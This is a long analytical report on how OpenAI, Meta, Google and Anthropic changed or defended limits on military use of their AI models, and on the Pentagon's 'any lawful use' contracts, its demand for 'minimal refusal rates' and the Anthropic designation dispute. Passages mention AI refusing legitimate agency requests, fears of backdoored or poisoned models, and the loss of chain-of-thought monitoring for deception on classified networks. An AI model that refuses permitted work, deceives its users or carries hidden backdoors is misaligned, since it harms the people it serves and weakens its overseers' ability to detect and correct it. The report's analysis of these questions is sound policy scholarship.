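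Defenders of the revisions can reply that company rules are no more democratic. Rosen, a critic of the Pentagon's conduct, similarly argues that companies and officials negotiate their safeguards in private, under time pressure and without oversight from Congress, and that these terms cannot replace proper rules. This is right, but it is a reason for Congress to legislate, not for companies to drop their limits before it does. A company could also make its limits temporary. Turner, the researcher who later resigned from DeepMind, drafted a policy under which Google could retire its limits once Congress had passed substantial legislation on the same uses. The democratic argument shows that a company should not have the last word on military policy, but a company can still decline certain work while the law is unsettled.

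### Harmless work and outdated rules

OpenAI's and Meta's bans could block targeting, but also harmless uses such as bug-hunting or helping an air force mechanic search a maintenance manual, and blocking those makes nobody safer. The companies could have kept their bans and listed exceptions, though defenders of the revisions can answer that such a list soon goes out of date and that cautious lawyers will avoid anything not on it. But since October 2025 OpenAI has required customers to get approval for national security work, which shows that a company can restrict a whole field and still approve harmless projects one at a time.

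A harder objection is that the models are general-purpose. A system that an army installs to summarise manuals can also summarise intelligence on people it may want to kill. With this in mind, Google employees asked the company in their 2026 letter to refuse all classified work, because Google could not monitor or limit the use of its models on networks cut off from the internet. This would still have allowed a good deal of military paperwork on ordinary networks, where Google can see some of what customers do. It would also have excluded harmless classified work, such as translating captured documents, and Google would have had to accept that loss or find another way to check how its models were used.

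Companies also have reason to revise a rule when its wording is outdated. Google wrote its list in 2018, before anyone sold large language models to the public, and Meta first wrote its clause for a research model that few people could obtain. Hassabis told Axios that much of the technology had since become a commodity. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but that some countries were building them. A company should change a rule if it misjudged what the rule would prevent.

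But Google's weapons rule was about injury to people and did not depend on any particular technology. Missiles are no less harmful because more companies can write software for them. Now that AI is better understood, there are also new reasons for caution. The DeepMind researcher pointed out that Google offers general-purpose models that nobody has specifically trained or evaluated for weapons or surveillance. Writing a rule before the company knows what it will cost also has one advantage over writing it later, because nobody has yet offered the company money to change it.

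Early rules can still set a limit in the wrong place, as the interceptor case suggests, but that is a reason to move the limit. Turner's draft, for instance, allowed defences against incoming munitions while requiring human control over each use of force against other targets. The argument that the rules were outdated therefore supports a revision of this kind, which Google did not make.

### Leaving the work to less careful suppliers

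When Google stayed out of military AI, other companies took the work. *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* names Anduril, Northrop Grumman and Palantir, and concludes that refusing to engage does not remove the risks. On this view, if the Pentagon will get the software anyway, it is better for careful engineers to build it.

This argument holds only if the careful company stays careful after it joins, and Google's classified contract gives little reason to think it will. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Nolan that on the available evidence its terms were "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. A willing new supplier also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power over any other supplier that asks for limits. And every company can tell itself that its rivals are worse. If they all accept the argument, none will refuse to supply the Pentagon, which then never has to consider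 why a company might refuse.

Google and OpenAI employees tried to break this pattern in early 2026 with a joint letter urging their executives to "stand together" against the Pentagon's demands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Turner concedes that not every company would have joined, because Elon Musk's xAI would still have supplied the Pentagon with its models.

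Supporters of engagement can argue that a company that takes part can fix errors, advise officers and turn down the worst projects, while an absent one has no influence. Google, for example, left the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. However, the companies would have to show results to support this argument, and classification makes that difficult. This is unfair to a company that has quietly prevented something terrible, but the public cannot give credit for restraint it cannot see. The argument has some force for a specialised product, where the supplier knows the purpose and can refuse, but much less for a general model that the customer runs out of the supplier's sight.

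### A better rule, the right to change it and an honest announcement

Critics often merge three complaints: that the new rule is worse, that the company had no right to change the old one, and that it hid the change. AlterNet published an objection that Google had consulted neither its staff nor the public, and also quoted a human rights advocate who called the company a "corporate war machine". The objection about consultation would stand even if the new principles were excellent, and a unanimous staff vote for them would not answer the advocate's charge.

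On the content of the rules, OpenAI's record is mixed. Its January 2024 text allowed useful work but left the rules on targeting unclear, which a few more sentences could have fixed. Meta had a good reason to let contractors process maintenance documents, but a much weaker one for admitting Germany and leaving out Poland. Google has the weakest case because it replaced the narrowest restriction of the three with the vaguest text.

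Judging by the public documents, all three companies were legally free to change their rules. Whether they were morally free to do so depends on who had relied on the old ones. OpenAI and Meta had put their bans in the terms of use that customers accepted, but presumably few customers chose a model because soldiers could not use it. Google had published its promise in order to settle a dispute with its staff. Employees who stayed because of that promise, or joined later, worked there partly on the understanding that Google would keep it.

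Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A Google director had left over the Pentagon contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). People in their position can leave, but they cannot take back improvements they have already made to the company's technology. Google therefore owed its staff a warning and a reason before it dropped its promise, though it was not obliged to keep that promise forever, whatever happened.

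The DeepMind founders had stronger grounds to object, since they sold their company on a condition about military use. But someone who is promised something can release the other party from the promise, and Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, has defended Google's change.

Whether the companies were open about the changes is a separate question. Meta announced its exemption and named its partners but did not disclose the terms. OpenAI described its deletion as a clarification, and Google did not mention its deletion in the announcement. An honest notice would have quoted the old text, listed what the new text allowed and explained why. Companies may fear that such a notice will turn a modest correction into a scandal, but OpenAI got bad headlines within two days without one.

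People who might accept a decision can still object to how it was made. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its 2026 Pentagon deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Fortune, 2026).

A company that changes its rules quietly may still be right to change them, but it can avoid explaining why it needed that particular change. OpenAI stayed silent, though it could fairly easily have defended the DARPA project on secure open-source software in public. When Hassabis explained Google's shift to Axios, he said the company could help defend against cyber and biological attacks. Google's old list had allowed both, so these examples don't show why the company needed to change it.

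## July 2025 to May 2026: the limits move into Pentagon contracts

From the summer of 2025, the most important limits on the American armed forces' use of AI were in contracts that the public mostly could not read. On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had disclosed its agreement a month earlier. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to work through a series of steps.

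*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) identified Anthropic's agreement as an "other transaction", a type of deal outside the government's main rulebook for federal contracts. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that the rulebook gives ordinary contracts standard clauses and a procedure for disputes, while the parties to an other transaction have only the terms they write themselves. A developer that wants a limit on military use, or a way to enforce one, has to negotiate it into the agreement.

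### What the released documents show

The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and in 2026 obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

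The companies had agreed to give advice as well as software. An information-sharing clause in all four agreements let the Pentagon give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on what their current and future models could do and comment on the department's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, where participants play through a simulated crisis. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries used AI and lead seminars on responsible AI.

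Another provision had the companies forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. The Pentagon had good reason to ask, since the companies know about those models before anyone else and understand them best. Heidy Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the companies' forecasts had so far been backed by little evidence. The Pentagon could address most of her objection by paying someone independent to check the forecasts.

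The documents are much less informative about usage limits. The Intercept quotes no list of forbidden uses from the 2025 agreements, though the redactions may hide one. OpenAI had said that all uses under its contract must be consistent with its usage policies. If they had to be, an officer who wanted a model to rank strike targets faced the same uncertainty as any other customer under the January 2024 policy. From October 2025, the officer would have needed OpenAI's approval.

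Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thought the documents cast doubt on the limits the companies claimed to have set. She pointed out that the companies had signed contracts to work on "autonomous systems" well before they began to speak of firm red lines on autonomous weapons. The phrase is too broad to prove much, since it covers drones that map minefields as well as drones that attack people. But the contracts do show that the companies had agreed to help with military autonomy in general, and that their later limits ruled out only some of that work.

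### The memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out a new AI strategy in a memo to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The deadline formally applied only to Pentagon officials, but in practice contractors had until then to accept the new standard or risk losing the work.

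Under a usage policy, a military request must be both lawful and permitted by the developer. "Any lawful use" removes the second requirement, so an officer would have no reason to check OpenAI's or Google's policy. Using AI to rank strike targets for an officer to approve is easily lawful, because the laws of war allow attacks on military targets and do not forbid planners from using software to prioritise them.

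Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical restrictions as well as contractual ones. On her reading, the department does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful request because of its developer's safety policy.

The rest of the memo was mostly about speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not behave as people intend. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

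He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute. Many of the Pentagon's rules on AI are internal policies, so the board might be able to waive them without asking Congress.

The Pentagon argued for a single standard on the grounds that military software must be available for every lawful purpose. A single standard also has a practical benefit, since a commander in the middle of an operation should not have to remember which supplier objects to what. But the memo went beyond standardising the suppliers' limits and left the law as the only limit. The General Services Administration later drafted a similar clause for civilian AI contracts, according to Tillipman.

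### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

Anthropic would not accept the new standard without two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI and the Pentagon had begun negotiating only two days earlier, according to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post comparing the deals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

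OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also published part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It also says the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

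That condition makes the ban much narrower than it appears. Suppose Pentagon policy requires a person to approve every strike by one type of drone. Using an OpenAI model to direct that drone without that approval would violate the policy, and therefore the contract. But if no law or policy requires approval for a second type of drone, the clause does not prohibit the model from directing it alone. The Pentagon has promised OpenAI only that it will follow rules it already had to follow. However, breaking those rules would now also breach the contract, and OpenAI could end the deal in response.

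Those rules are also looser than "human control" suggests. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and senior officials can authorise weapons that choose their own targets.

OpenAI's red line has no such condition. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, later told The Intercept that the signed agreement also reflected the company's red lines, including the one on autonomous weapons. The published clause covers only part of that red line. The rest of the agreement may go further, since the government blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight" in the version released to The Intercept.

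An officer who asks the model to rank strike targets and then approves each one stays within the clause, since the model is not directing a weapon. The clause also bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules, but the officer still gives that approval. The clause sets no standard for how carefully the officer must consider each target, so approving a hundred names in ten minutes would formally count as a hundred human decisions.

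If the Pentagon later dropped the officer and sent the list straight to armed drones, whether the contract allowed this would depend on what Pentagon policy required by then. OpenAI says later policy changes would not matter, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes that OpenAI appears to be wrong, based on the published wording, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law. The wording does seem to support that conclusion, because the sentence about human control has no date. The only dated reference is to the January 2023 version of directive 3000.09, in a separate sentence about testing autonomous systems before use. At most, that would fix the testing requirement.

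The published text on surveillance was also weak at first. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws. OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March, amid protests from employees and a boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

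Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the amendment was an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because existing law lets agencies analyse commercial data about Americans. In remarks that thezvi reproduced, he then described how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer might get around it. The lawyer would argue that searching bought data is not "surveillance", because the word has a narrow meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause mentions. The lawyer would also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuing activity, so they don't cover a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight.

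Tillipman had a different worry, about the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks for one thing and the model also produces a profile of an American, the Pentagon could say it never intended the profile. Contracts can address this by defining surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, but the published text does not define surveillance.

The amendment shows that public pressure could improve a classified contract within days, but it dealt only with surveillance. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

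### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

A model can refuse a request that the contract allows. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A military version would need different training or filters to be useful for that work.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that one of the released contract documents, an update to the 2025 agreement labelled P00003, listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would deliver. The document defined these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates", but did not specify which requests they should stop refusing. In a separate document signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded version of P00003.

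OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Evans said the document appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that the department had removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is slightly narrower, because it leaves open whether an earlier contract included the phrase.

A Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon gave a less consistent account. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The attorney first confirmed that P00003 was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the attorney withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the attorney said that the document was not the final version and that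 the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

In between, Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft, promised to explain how the department had come to release it, and then stopped replying.

The documents and OpenAI's statement establish that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but not that OpenAI agreed. The signature of 6 February is the best evidence that it did, but OpenAI could have signed a corrected P00003 while the Pentagon's records office released the wrong file. The contract of 27 February has a section under the same heading about mission models, but its text is blacked out. Publishing that section, or the corrected P00003 if one exists, could largely settle whether OpenAI agreed.

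Khlaaf took the phrase to mean a model with "little or no safeguards". It could mean that, but a developer can also reduce refusals for ordinary reasons. A bomb-disposal team, for example, needs answers about explosives that OpenAI would not want to give the public. OpenAI could allow those answers and still use separate filters to block other requests. The danger would depend on what the models stopped refusing and who made that choice.

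Khlaaf also objected to private companies such as OpenAI setting the guardrails for decisions in war that are a state's responsibility.

### Google's agreement of 27 April

Google signed its own classified agreement on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It amended Google's existing Pentagon contract and allowed use for "any lawful government purpose". The Information reported some of the wording, which Reuters and others then repeated.

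The parties agreed that the Pentagon "should not" use Google's system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, a term that here includes choosing targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". This covers more than OpenAI's clause in that it mentions target selection and applies whether or not any law or policy requires human control.

But "should not" is much weaker than the "will not" in OpenAI's contract. Lawyers normally write "will not" or "shall not" to create a duty that can be breached, and "should not" to express a recommendation or an expectation. Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the deal, called the sentence "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Fortune, 2026). Google's lawyers could reply that a sentence on which "the parties agree" must have some effect. A court might use it to interpret other parts of the contract, but it would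 be a poor basis for claiming that the Pentagon had broken a promise.

The sentence is also ambiguous about surveillance, because the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" could apply only to weapons or to both weapons and surveillance. On the second reading, Google advises against mass surveillance of Americans only when it lacks such oversight and control.

Another provision gives Google no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. If Google learned that an air force unit was using Gemini to pick targets with hardly any human checking, it could complain, but it could not use the contract to stop an operation that the Pentagon considered lawful. A contract can forbid particular uses and provide a remedy afterwards without letting a software supplier call off a military operation halfway through, which defenders can fairly say no government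 would allow.

Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Some arrangement like this makes sense because commercial filters would block a good deal of legitimate military work. The wording The Information reported doesn't let Google refuse a request or keep certain filters in place, although the full contract may. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited this difference as a reason to think Google's contract is more permissive than OpenAI's.

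Google's agreement therefore also permits ranking strike targets for an officer to approve. This is target selection, but the officer provides the human oversight. If the officer has only seconds for each name, a critic could say that the oversight is not "appropriate", which the reported text does not define, but the Pentagon could disagree and continue. If Gemini's filters blocked the ranking, the Pentagon could ask Google to change them and Google would have to help, whereas OpenAI could refuse such a request if its account of its own contract is right.

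### Safeguards, staff and existing law

OpenAI defends its deal more on how it supplies the models than on the contract's wording. It runs them only in the cloud, with a "safety stack" that combines the models' training with separate programs (classifiers) that screen requests and answers. It has promised not to supply a version with the guardrails off. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved, and OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. OpenAI also points out that the law already restricts domestic surveillance by the military.

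A Google spokesperson defended the company by saying that providing API access to its commercial models, "with industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers.

Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be OpenAI's most meaningful protection, because a filter can stop a forbidden use before it happens. A company can end its contract over a breach only after the harm is done, and even then the government may keep using the model. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

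The filters have a legal weakness, though, because the contract allows all lawful purposes and the published text does not settle whether OpenAI may block one of them. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about the wording because they believed that, under an "all lawful use" contract, a developer could not legally build filters to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. If they were right, the surveillance amendment mattered more than its loopholes suggest, because it gave OpenAI a contractual reason to block surveillance requests. OpenAI has no equally clear reason to block requests to rank targets.

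Altman's remarks to his staff, as Tillipman reports them, also suggest that the safeguards depend on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate them. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. He also told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

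That last remark also limits what company staff can do. Under the released version of the contract, OpenAI's engineers help government employees use the system and can work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. An engineer there would learn far more about what the model is doing than anyone in San Francisco. She could warn if it ranked targets badly, but the published terms do not give her the power to stop it.

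OpenAI also argues that supplying its models only through the cloud keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would have to run a model on the device. A drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link does need an onboard model. But while the connection holds, a model in a data centre could choose targets and send the coordinates to a drone with no person in between. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the distinction between cloud and on-device models made no difference.

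Turner objected that the term "API access" in Google's defence gives the wrong impression, because people imagine requests travelling to Google, which can check them. He guessed that Google would install servers inside a sealed military data centre with no connection to the company. This would technically be an API, but Google would not see the requests. Turner has no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but a commander is unlikely to send mission details to Google's ordinary servers.

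Turner raises another concern in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, one that applies whatever the customer intends. Developers look for signs that a model is deceiving its users partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner expects that nobody trained to do this will read Gemini's reasoning on a classified network. OpenAI's arrangement looks better in this respect, if its safety researchers can actually see enough of what the models do.

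Even a supplier that has long worked on classified networks may know little about how the military uses its tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war.

Existing law is a real protection, but it binds the Pentagon whatever its contracts contain, so OpenAI and Google did not add it. The Pentagon's lawyers are the first to interpret that law, and often the only ones before an operation. Tillipman expects a supplier that disagrees to get an answer months or years later, if at all.

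OpenAI's arrangement still seems clearly better than Google's, since OpenAI kept control of its filters and made promises in binding language. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well the filters work.

### The drone swarm contest

A few weeks before the OpenAI deal, Google withdrew from the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. It told the government on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal. The decision followed an ethics review, according to internal records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

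Google's official reason was a lack of resources. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that it wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Both reasons may be partly true, but Google would have known most of this when it entered, so the ethics review is the likelier explanation. The review is good evidence that people inside Google could still stop a project a year after the company deleted its promise about weapons.

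Other developers were less reluctant. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir also got through the first round, according to BGR. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that even Anthropic had submitted a proposal, during its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Anthropic may have regarded a person giving spoken orders to a swarm as sufficient human control. Google's reviewers evidently had doubts about some part of the project, but the company has not published their reasons.

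News of the withdrawal came out on 28 April, the day after Google signed its classified agreement. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* concluded that Google was treating general-purpose models as a separate category that it would sell. Under the classified agreement, a soldier could still use Gemini to help plan a swarm attack without a proposal going to a Google reviewer who could reject it.

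### Eight companies on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks. It named seven in the morning and added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no restrictions beyond the law. The systems would run on Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified up to secret, and on Impact Level 7 networks, the next level up. It was not clear how the department would use them, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

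Several of the eight, such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, mainly supply computing rather than develop leading models. The Pentagon can get a model through another company's platform, and the developer's limits then depend on its contract with that company. That contract may differ from anything the developer has agreed with the Pentagon directly.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research and technology, called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic. He said the biggest technology companies were now supporting the armed services "for all lawful use cases". He has also argued that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its relations with Anthropic, because the best supplier can change from month to month. Using several suppliers is sensible, but it also lets the Pentagon move work away from a developer that asks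 for limits.

By September the Pentagon had shown that it could replace Anthropic fairly quickly. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael said that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, had moved months earlier. That platform grew out of Project Maven, the programme Google left in 2018, and Claude had reportedly used it to propose targets in the Iran campaign. Michael said that soldiers on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both, but he did not say whether other models had taken over proposing targets.

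## 2026: Anthropic keeps two limits and goes to court

OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their limits without any public threat from the government. Anthropic kept two of its limits in February 2026 after the Pentagon threatened it, so its case is the best test so far of whether a developer will keep its own limits under pressure. But Anthropic had already loosened its rules for government customers more than once.

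### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned designing, marketing, helping to distribute or using weapons. It also barred businesses from using Claude for "battlefield management applications" and made no exception for governments. A new version, the *Usage Policy* (2024), took effect on 6 June 2024. The ban on battlefield management remained, but in contracts with selected governments Anthropic could now "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judged the safeguards adequate.

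Anthropic also dropped the word "utilize" from the item on weapons, which still banned producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them. It probably did not mean to permit their use, since a separate rule still covered acts of violence. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* summarises the new policy for users but mentions neither the clause on governments nor the removal of "utilize". OpenAI had announced the deletion of its military ban in much the same way a few months earlier.

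By late June 2024, Anthropic had described its first exceptions, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The company said it would keep its restrictions on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and "the design or use of weapons".

On 7 November 2024, three days after Meta exempted the American government from its Llama ban, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon's cloud, according to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). The uses they named included reviewing documents and helping officials with urgent decisions. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude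 would run on a Palantir system accredited for secret information. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* treated this as a change of stance like Meta's. Anthropic had written the necessary clause five months earlier, but it was now offering Claude for much more than foreign intelligence analysis.

Anthropic kept expanding its exceptions, and by January 2026 its terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither limit covered ranking strike targets for an officer to approve, and Claude reportedly proposed targets in the Iran campaign.

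The public rules are much stricter. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* online in November 2026 forbids customers from developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It still contains the clause on government contracts, so it doesn't show what any particular army may do with Claude.

### From the demand to the designation

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a standard that Hegseth extended to every AI contract the following January. Officials had already clashed with Anthropic over its limits on domestic surveillance, which had fewer exceptions than its competitors' limits, according to Gizmodo.

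Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to give up the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From early December, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Their private exchange stayed polite, but the public dispute was harsher. Amodei argued for "bright red lines" in a long essay in January, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

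Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

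Anthropic refused on 26 February but was willing to keep talking. It said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026).

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a large defence supplier, from hosting Claude even for customers with no connection to the military.

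The formal determinations are dated 3 March, and Anthropic received its notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

### The Pentagon's case

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which Parnell called a "simple, common-sense request" that would stop Anthropic from jeopardising operations.

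Even if the Pentagon planned neither use, it had reasons to object to the two limits. It argued that Congress, the courts and the president set the limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier must not add its own. A limit can also hinder work that nobody would call mass surveillance. For example, an analyst might trace a foreign spy network through purchased phone records, many of which belong to Americans. Under "any lawful use" she would have to satisfy the department's lawyers, but under Anthropic's terms she would also have to work out what the company means by "mass".

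Michael also said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. But if Michael's account is right, this arrangement would work badly in an emergency, when a commander is most likely to need an exception.

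The rest of the Pentagon's case was about trust. In a four-page memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's restrictive terms had made it a risk, and that the risk grew when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. That last charge referred to a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another contractor. Michael feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, or supply a model with hidden biases or back doors.

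The government also cited Claude's refusal in 2025 of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The refusals are evidence that a developer's safeguards can block legitimate public work, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

By the summer, the government had stopped claiming in Lin's court that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Its lawyers argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Any AI supplier could do that, and Lin noted that the government had singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company.

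### Anthropic's case

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law on surveillance had not kept up with the technology. His example was the personal data that agencies can lawfully buy and combine with AI. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent the surveillance Anthropic feared. The company also told the Pentagon that Claude might gather more about Americans than the user intended.

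Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Anthropic denied wanting a veto. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon made military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the department was entitled to choose another supplier and offered to help it switch. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one and Claude as essential to it in the other.

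In court, Anthropic answered the fear of sabotage with technical evidence that the government did not rebut. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. After that, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, alter the model or switch it off. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its providers also test.

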